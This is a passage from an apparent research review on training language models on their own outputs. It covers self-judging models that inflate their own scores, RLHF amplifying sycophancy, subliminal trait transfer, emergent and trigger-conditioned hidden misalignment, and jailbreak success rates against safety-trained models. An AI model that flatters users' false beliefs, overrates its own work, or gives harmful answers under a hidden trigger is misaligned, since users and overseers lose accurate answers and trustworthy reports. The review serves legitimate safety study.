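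These biographies were unfiltered, and a temperature of 0.9 favours common associations only slightly, so selection probably explains little of the increase. More likely, the network amplified patterns in its training data, as the first imSitu model did with human labels. The changes in GPT-2's use of connectives and question marks over generations, described earlier, also occurred without a filter.

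### Models that judge their own responses

A model that filters its own responses may favour the habits that produced them. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models repeatedly revise their own work, accepting a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. The acceptance step works like a filter, although the procedure does not change the model's weights.

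GPT-4 and Gemini scored their own translations from Yoruba on a scale from −25 to 0, and a human rater scored 50 translations from each stage. GPT-4's scores were on average 8.1 points higher than the human rater's for its first translations and 14.6 points higher after ten rounds of revision. For Gemini, the gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6 points. The human rater found no measurable improvement in the translations. In one case, GPT-4 raised its score from −11 to a perfect 0 over two revisions, while the human score was −11 both at the start and at the end. The original sentence was about mice that no longer had diabetes, but the final translation was about rats that had developed it.

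Some of this inflation would occur even with an unbiased judge, because scores contain random errors. Accepting only responses with higher scores selects those that were scored too high by chance as well as those that really improved.

Self-preference also appears in newer models. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write test texts in four languages, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated each text into English, and the model that had written the text ranked the translations. Each model gave its own translations the best average rank, between 1.12 and 1.22, while the other two models ranked them between 1.46 and 1.78 on average. The other models may also be biased, so this comparison measures relative favouritism, not error against a true ranking.

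Part of the advantage came from the texts. When a separate scoring system judged the translations, each model tended to do better on texts it had written, by 0.09 to 0.24 places. The advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places when the models also did the judging. A model that writes its own practice problems and marks the answers could therefore favour itself through both the problems and the marking.

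If a model overrates all its responses equally, a filter that keeps the highest-scoring ones will still select the same responses. A filter with a fixed pass mark will be weaker because more responses will pass, as happened when Song and colleagues' code model reviewed its own programs. The damage is more serious if the model overrates some mistakes more than others.

Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time, makes one habitual mistake 30% of the time and makes other mistakes 10% of the time. When it judges its own answers, it accepts 80% of the correct ones, 90% of the habitual mistakes and 20% of the other mistakes.

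| Rounds of filtering and training | Correct | Habitual mistake | Other mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 35.1% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 60.9% | 38.5% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% |

Accuracy rises in the first round because the filter removes most of the unusual mistakes. It falls in later rounds as the habitual mistake displaces correct answers, so an experiment with only one round would show only the improvement.

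Training on self-generated text might also strengthen self-preference, but the evidence so far suggests only a small effect. *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B on answers to 52,000 prompts, then had them choose between pairs of answers. After training on its own answers, each model chose answers from its own family less than one percentage point more often than before. Training on the other model's answers had a larger effect, with Llama choosing Mixtral-based answers 2.3 points more often and Mixtral choosing Llama-based ones 4.4 points more often.

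### How a learned reward can spread sycophancy

Developers often filter responses with a reward model trained on human preferences, which can add people's biases to those the language model already has. These include typicality bias, which is a preference for common responses, and a preference for sycophancy, which here means endorsing a user's false belief.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the covariance rule for two ways of using a learned reward. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β, a response's weight at the optimum is exp(reward/β). In best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N samples, the weight is U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher. This is the chance that none of the other N − 1 samples scores higher. The average of this weight is 1/N if there are no ties,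 so the change in the trait's rate is

N × Cov(U^(N−1), b).

Rejection sampling with a reward model trains on responses selected in this way, so the formula also describes its training data. In both cases the covariance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current rate of sycophancy, so a model that almost never endorses false beliefs will change little.

Training can make sycophancy more common even when the reward model gives corrections a higher average score. Suppose half of a model's responses correct the user and get a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user. A tenth of these are charming and get a reward of 3, while the rest get 0, so the average reward for agreement is only 0.3. With a strong penalty for moving away from the original model (β = 4), training reduces agreement from 50% to 46%. But agreement rises to 52% at β = 1 and to 85% at β = 0.5, because a weaker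 penalty gives the few highest-scoring responses much more weight.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user either suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsements had a higher average reward. They then sampled N responses from an ordinary fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As N increased, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others.

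These results concern a learned reward, so they give no reason to expect sycophancy to grow when a model trains on its own responses, either unfiltered or checked against an answer key.

The researchers also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop agreement with false beliefs from increasing, which is a fixed penalty on every agreeing response. In the example with β = 0.5, a penalty of 0.86 would keep the rate at 50%. They have not tested this correction in training, and it requires reliably detecting agreement, which can be difficult when users phrase things indirectly.

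### Traits hidden in unrelated text

A filter can remove only what it detects, and some traits pass between models through text that seems unrelated to them. This effect is called subliminal learning. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student, which began from the same model as the teacher, also developed a preference for owls.

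Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, called a steering vector, which slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. When the researchers removed the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, the students picked up almost none of the preference.

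This mechanism would explain why the effect depends on a shared model, because the same preference changes different models' numbers in different ways. When Blank and colleagues steered an OLMo model towards a trait, the OLMo model became worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait.

In self-training, the teacher and student are usually versions of the same model, which is where traits should transmit most strongly. When a model trains on its own ordinary samples, the teacher and student do not differ, so there is nothing to transmit. The risk arises when a developer trains a fresh copy on data from a model given special instructions, or from a later version that has acquired a fault. Some rejection-sampling methods restart from the original weights, but this would not necessarily keep the fault out.

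#### How robust the effect is

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA, commonly used to save memory, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The transmitted preferences were strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. They also depended on the prompt. With one LoRA setting, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the standard system prompt from training and 12.9% without it, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

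Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transmission when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. They also used versions of Pythia that differed in their random initial weights, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. Control students were trained on neutral numbers. The table counts runs in which the student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal. The last column gives the median increase in that probability among these runs.

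| What teacher and student shared | Share of runs above every control | Median increase, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but transmission is far stronger when both models start fine-tuning from the same pretrained model.

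The two teams may have studied partly different effects. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that appeared equally often, and these still transmitted 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo-1B models. A very small model may pick up a cruder signal than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Nief and colleagues used.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes developed preferences similar but not identical to their teachers'. Testing only for the original trait could therefore miss a change.

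#### Harmful traits and on-policy training

A student model trained on its own responses can still acquire a teacher's faults if the teacher scores those responses. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned teachers to give harmful responses on a narrow subject, such as medical advice. They then took the safe model the teachers had started from and trained students from it on harmless prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average rate of harmful but coherent responses was 6.7% before any of this training and 83.3% in the teachers. It reached 57.6% in students trained on the teachers' filtered responses and 67.2% in students trained on their own responses as scored by the teachers.

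Askin and colleagues tested whether the teachers were just rewarding the few harmful responses that the students wrote. When training Qwen3-14B, they removed such responses before every update, which left 80% to 85% of the samples. After three passes, the students were as harmful as those trained without the filter. But when the prompts were mathematics problems, the Llama students' rate was only 24.5%, so the choice of prompts affected how much of the trait they acquired.

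Askin and colleagues also used the same procedure in reverse, training harmful students with a safe teacher, and the rate of harmful responses fell almost to that of the original model.

### Selecting against a trait

The covariance rule also applies when a filter selects against a trait. In the opening example, if the filter accepted 40% of the flattering responses and 50% of the others, the share of flattering responses would fall from 60% to 55% after one round and to 33% after five.

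Shimabucoro and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt from one or more models, kept the one that scored best on a chosen property, and fine-tuned on it. They call this deliberate selection active inheritance. Selecting the least toxic responses reduced toxicity by up to 40% relative to the base model. Selecting for varied vocabulary increased lexical diversity by up to 43%.

Without such selection, toxicity rose by at least 8% after training in five of six teacher-student pairings, although the prompts were neutral. This is possibly because fine-tuning undid some of the models' earlier safety training. Selection therefore had to offset an increase that fine-tuning tended to cause anyway.

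Selection works only if the samples include a better response. If 10% of a model's responses to a prompt are toxic, five samples will almost always include at least one that is not toxic. If 90% are toxic, all five will be toxic 59% of the time. Sampling from several models can help if they don't all fail on the same prompts.

The experiments on selection covered toxicity, length and vocabulary. Shimabucoro and colleagues measured social bias only in models trained without selection, where it rose in some cases and fell in others, so their results do not show whether selection reduces stereotypes. Selecting responses by an automatic score also reinforces other traits that tend to occur in responses with good scores. For example, if a toxicity classifier wrongly penalised harmless mentions of a minority group, a model trained on the selected responses would mention that group less often.

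## How self-trained models behave in unfamiliar situations

A model that scores well on problems like those in its training data can still do worse when the problems, wording or context change. The RLHF models that Kirk and colleagues trained lost at least as much performance as SFT models when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles. A self-distilled model failed the path-finding task completely when some edges were missing.

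High scores on training problems are weak evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on existing solutions to mathematics problems until they answered the training problems almost perfectly. Accuracy on these problems then fell considerably when the researchers made the response begin with "First" or "We know that" instead of the opening words of the memorised solution. It fell least on problems that a model had learned to solve in its own way before memorising the given solution. The models had not written these solutions, but a model that sees the same self-generated dataset many times could also come to rely on memorised solutions.

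### Reasoning with fewer doubts

Models reasoning at length often write words such as "wait" or "maybe" when they reconsider a step. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that context-guided self-distillation can train this habit out of a model, because a teacher that has seen the solution has little to reconsider.

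They describe the richness of the teacher's context c by how much it reduces uncertainty about the correct response y* to a question x:

I(y*; c | x) = H(y* | x) − H(y* | x, c)

where H is entropy. If four responses were equally likely to be the correct one and the context ruled out two of them, the context would provide log 2, or 0.69 nats, of information.

To vary this richness, the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, different amounts of help on 100 mathematics problems that it had solved in one to four of eight attempts. They then counted how often its answers used ten words that tend to signal uncertainty.

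| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model wrote after seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A correct solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the fall in uncertainty words comes from the responses being shorter. Response length fell by a factor of seven between no help and the full solution, while the rate of uncertainty words fell by a factor of three, from 14.0 to 4.7 per 1,000 tokens.

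Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses that it had written either without help or after seeing the full solution.

| Training responses | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Written without help | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Written after seeing the solution | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

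The model wrote both sets of responses, and all of them were correct, so neither self-generation nor correctness explains the difference. The guided responses left out most of the searching and checking that the model needs when it has no solution to look at. The two sets probably also differed in likelihood, because a response that is natural after seeing a solution may be improbable without it. Unfamiliar text could therefore account for some of the damage.

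On-policy training had a similar effect when Kim and colleagues used Hübotter and colleagues' method and gave the teacher a full solution as extra information. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% of its starting value for the DeepSeek model, 12% for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and 46% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's score from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's solution made the drop smaller, but the DeepSeek model still finished below its starting score. A learning rate ten times lower only delayed the decline.

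One problem that the self-distilled model got wrong was to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the three columns add up to 99. The model worked out that the digits in the top row must add up to 8 and that each column's two digits must add up to 9. It then counted ten options for each column and answered 1,000, without applying the condition on the top row. The model trained with GRPO kept checking its conditions and reached the correct answer, 45.

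#### Are the uncertainty words themselves useful?

The loss of uncertainty words could be a side effect of some other damage rather than a cause of the decline in scores. To test this, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on the ten uncertainty words, even in correct responses. The model's responses became shorter and its scores fell, though by less than with self-distillation. This is evidence that losing the words contributes to the decline. Penalising ten equally common but neutral words would be a useful control, since penalising any words in correct responses interferes with learning from them.

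Asking the teacher to express more uncertainty helped only a little. With the solution still in its prompt, the teacher used 31.4 uncertainty words per response instead of 8.8, but students trained this way still lost a lot of accuracy. The instruction changed the teacher's wording but did not make it search for an answer it already had.

*Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), however, reports that uncertainty words became more frequent during on-policy self-distillation, and that incorrect responses contained more of them than correct ones. A modified method produced fewer of these words, along with shorter responses and higher accuracy. The association shows that more uncertainty words are not always better, but it does not show that hesitation is harmful, because difficult problems may cause both hesitation and mistakes. Other training methods can also reduce uncertainty words. In *Process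 Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), GRPO markedly reduced self-correction on AIME 2025.

Self-distillation does not always harm mathematical performance either. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used a fixed teacher and improved AIME scores. The starting model may matter, since a model that seldom reconsiders its work loses less if training weakens that habit.

After on-policy distillation, a model can state too much confidence in its final answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) proposes correcting this by basing the stated confidence on the model's own sampled responses. The method leaves the teacher's guidance on the reasoning unchanged, so a model could learn to report its uncertainty accurately without relearning to act on it.

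### Why familiar problems hide the damage

Hübotter and colleagues found that self-distillation made responses shorter and more accurate. Kim and colleagues later got different results, which they attribute to task coverage, meaning the variety of problems a model has to handle. Hübotter and colleagues used a chemistry dataset with 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the test questions came from the same types. Their programming experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing, although the final test included hidden test cases. Kim and colleagues trained on about 14,000 different mathematics problems and tested on separate competitions.

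To vary coverage, one experiment trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, self-distillation's training score fell behind GRPO's.

On new problems from AIME 2024 and MATH500, self-distillation hurt performance most with the smallest training sets, where it had looked most efficient. GRPO improved more on new problems as its training set grew, and its responses became longer.

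A model's training score can rise even as the model gets worse at unfamiliar problems. Suppose its first approach works on 95% of familiar problems and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and reconsidering fixes half of the failures. If the model stops reconsidering, its success rate falls by 2.5 percentage points on familiar problems and 30 on unfamiliar ones. If training also improves the first approach on familiar problems by more than 2.5 points, the score on those problems will still rise.

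This experiment changed repetition as well as coverage, because a model that trains on fewer problems sees each one more often. The difficulty of the test problems also matters. After training on the full dataset, self-distilled Qwen3-8B improved from 67% to 73% on the AMC, an easier competition, but fell from 25% to 23% on AIME 2024. A test on new but fairly easy problems could therefore also miss the damage.

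### Harmful behaviour that appears only in some contexts

Unfamiliar contexts can also reveal harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave dangerous medical advice, praised Nazis and lied. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to a much broader range of it.

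Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that some remedies hide misalignment without removing it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

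#### Bad advice with and without an explanation

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the training prompts so that they ask for the bad behaviour or give a legitimate reason for it. Fitting the data then depends less on the model becoming generally malicious. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether this works better when the training responses come from the model itself. They call this on-policy training, but the original model wrote the responses, which stayed the same throughout training.

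The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on about 5,000 pieces of bad security advice, written either by GPT-4.1 or by Qwen3-32B. The training prompts either asked for bad advice as a teaching example or were plain security questions. The researchers then asked the model eight unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly. They asked each question with and without a trigger, a note saying that the answer was for a security training class. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

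| Training prompt | Author of the advice | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for a bad example | Qwen3-32B | 0% | 11.6% |
| Asks for a bad example | GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Plain question | Qwen3-32B | 56.3% | 67.8% |
| Plain question | GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 65.9% |

With the educational framing, training GPT-4.1 on the other model's advice left it with hidden misalignment. When asked what it would wish for in a prompt that included the trigger, it gave misaligned answers 29.8% of the time. When trained on its own advice instead, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to any of the eight questions.

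This success did not extend to plain questions. GPT-4.1 wrote the advice both with and without the educational request, but without the request, its own advice led to more misalignment on ordinary questions than Qwen's did. Self-generation alone therefore does not protect against harmful content, since the protection depended on a prompt that made the content an appropriate response.

The size of the training update may explain this. Suppose that good and bad advice are the only options, and that GPT-4.1 gives bad advice 95% of the time when someone asks for a bad example. Training on bad advice pushes its logit up by 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. If GPT-4.1 gives bad advice to only 0.1% of plain questions, the push is 0.999, about 20 times as strong. So a model's own response can still be very unlikely given the prompt it is paired with in training. In a parallel experiment with insecure code, GPT-4.1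 wrote the code in reply to an educational request, and the researchers removed that request for the plain version.

The small push also suggests a less encouraging explanation for the 0% result. GPT-4.1 may have stayed safe partly because it learned almost nothing from training on what it already did when asked.

The code experiment gave the same result with the educational framing. GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers under the trigger after training on its own code, compared with 8.0% after training on Claude's. With plain prompts, however, its own code led to less misalignment on ordinary questions than Claude's (28.7% against 57.7%). Self-generated text was not consistently better or worse when nothing in the prompt explained the bad behaviour.

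#### Likelihood and the choice of model

Dubiński and colleagues also examined likelihood, using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Five models answered each question, and the researchers ranked the answers by their probability under the model to be trained. They then trained a separate copy of that model on the answers at each rank, with a prompt that presented the wrong answers as a game.

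With the same prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time after training on the most probable set. The rate rose to 8.7% for the fourth set and was 7.4% for the least probable. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 2.7% to 15.8% over the first four sets. But when the training data lacked the explanatory prompt, DeepSeek's rate was between 17.9% and 24.9% for every set, with a slight downward trend. Training on more probable text reduced the hidden misalignment only when the data included the prompt explaining the lies.

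This experiment does not fully separate the effect of likelihood from that of self-generation, because each model had written most of its highest-ranked answers. But misalignment also changed across the middle ranks, where the mix of authors changed gradually, which shows that the effect is more than a simple difference between a model's own text and everyone else's.

The benefit of self-generated text also varied between models, so a result for one model may not hold for another. On the trivia task, DeepSeek's misalignment under the training prompt was 2.1% after training on its own wrong answers, compared with 18.4% after training on Qwen's. Qwen's misalignment was 15.1% after training on its own wrong answers and 16.1% after training on DeepSeek's.

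### The cost of safety training

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax. This is a form of forgetting. Safety training also has to work on requests the developers did not anticipate.

In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the loss of capability that safety training can cause by having the model generate its own safety training data. For harmful prompts, they told the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, then kept the responses that a separate safety classifier accepted. For harmless prompts, the model answered normally. They then fine-tuned it on all the accepted responses without the added instruction.

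Their justification is similar to the earlier proof that filtering a model's own samples gives the closest distribution that passes the filter. Let p be the original model's distribution, α the share of its responses that the classifier accepts, and p⁺ its distribution over accepted responses alone. For any training distribution r made up only of accepted responses,

KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺).

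The first term is unavoidable. It is 0.105 nats if the classifier accepts 90% of responses and 3.0 nats if it accepts 5%. The second term is zero only if r equals p⁺, so another model's responses usually add distance. The instruction to refuse also adds some distance, because it changes which refusals are common.

Without the instruction, the model produced too few refusals. Lee and colleagues tried a version that kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time would pass this test only 3% of the time, so the training data mostly covered prompts that the model already handled safely.

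#### What self-written safety data preserved

ThinkSafe made all seven models safer on average, and their average scores on four reasoning tests changed by between −1.0 and +3.5 points. Training on responses from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 changed those scores by between −5.1 and +2.6 points. For Qwen3-4B, ThinkSafe cut harmful responses on the HarmBench test from 38.2% to 9.6%, and the model's reasoning score rose from 74.5% to 77.2%.

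The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 changes not only which model wrote the responses but also their likelihood and content. Lee and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the author by swapping data between two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Qwen lost 22.6 points on reasoning when trained on the DeepSeek model's data. That would put it well below the DeepSeek model's own starting score, so imitating a weaker reasoner cannot explain the whole loss. But the two models also write in different styles, so the unfamiliar text could still be a cause.

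ThinkSafe relies on abilities the model already has. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work for a model with no earlier safety training, and that the safety classifier limits the quality of the data.

#### Fixed responses or guidance on current ones

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated ThinkSafe but trained all of the model's weights, whereas Lee and colleagues had used LoRA. Reasoning scores fell more in the repeat. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, lost 7.4 points, compared with 1.0 in the original study, although the repeat also used different reasoning tests, including programming.

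The paper's own method, OPSA, is on-policy self-distillation in which the teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, gets a safety instruction as extra information. In the table, the reasoning scores are averages over five tests, and the safety score combines harmful responses with refusals of harmless requests (higher is better).

| Model | Reasoning before | Reasoning, ThinkSafe | Reasoning, OPSA | Safety, ThinkSafe | Safety, OPSA |
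| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 | 44.3 | 48.0 | 82.7 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 | 67.8 | 72.0 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 83.3 | 86.6 | 96.1 | 96.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 90.8 | 93.1 |

ThinkSafe lowered reasoning scores by 3.5 points on average, and OPSA lowered them by 0.4. Both used self-generated responses, so the source of the text does not explain the difference.

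Fu and colleagues found that, on harmful prompts, the safety-prompted teacher's predictions differed from the original model's mostly in the first ten tokens, especially on openings such as "Sure" and "Here". This suggests that these early tokens determine whether the model refuses. SFT still trains on every token of a long response, including hundreds that have little to do with refusing.

Training on those other tokens can harm the model even if the model generated them. The gradients from individual samples cancel only on average, and training repeatedly on the same response prevents this. A teacher that supplies probabilities for all possible tokens produces a gradient of exactly zero wherever its probabilities match the student's.

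This suggests that training on full probabilities, and not just on fresh samples, may protect reasoning. Lee and colleagues found support for this when they kept ThinkSafe's fixed responses for Qwen3-0.6B but, on harmless prompts, trained the model to match its original probabilities for every token. Its reasoning score rose from 44.0% to 45.5%. On-policy self-distillation scored 45.7% but took more than ten times as long. Zuin and colleagues also found that when a teacher supplied full probabilities, who wrote the responses made little difference to forgetting. OPSA differs from ThinkSafe in its sampling, its use of full probabilities and its safety instruction, so its advantage cannot be credited to fresh sampling alone.

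The safety teachers also had extra information in their prompts, but they did not cause the losses that Kim and colleagues saw in mathematics. This may be because a safety instruction specifies little more than whether to refuse, while a full solution lets the teacher skip the reasoning that the student will need.

#### Refusals under attack

Jailbreaks, attempts to get round a model's safety training, test whether refusals hold in unfamiliar contexts. In one kind, the attacker supplies the beginning of a compliant response and has the model continue. These attacks succeeded against R1-Distill-1.5B 14.3% of the time after ThinkSafe and 3.6% after OPSA. None succeeded against the two larger Qwen models after OPSA. These results fit the finding that OPSA mainly changes the first few tokens.

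OPSA's advantage did not extend to every attack. It did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps revising its request in response to the target's replies. Jailbreak prompts written by people succeeded against R1-Distill-8B 20.9% of the time after OPSA and 10.8% after ThinkSafe, down from 57.0% for the original model.
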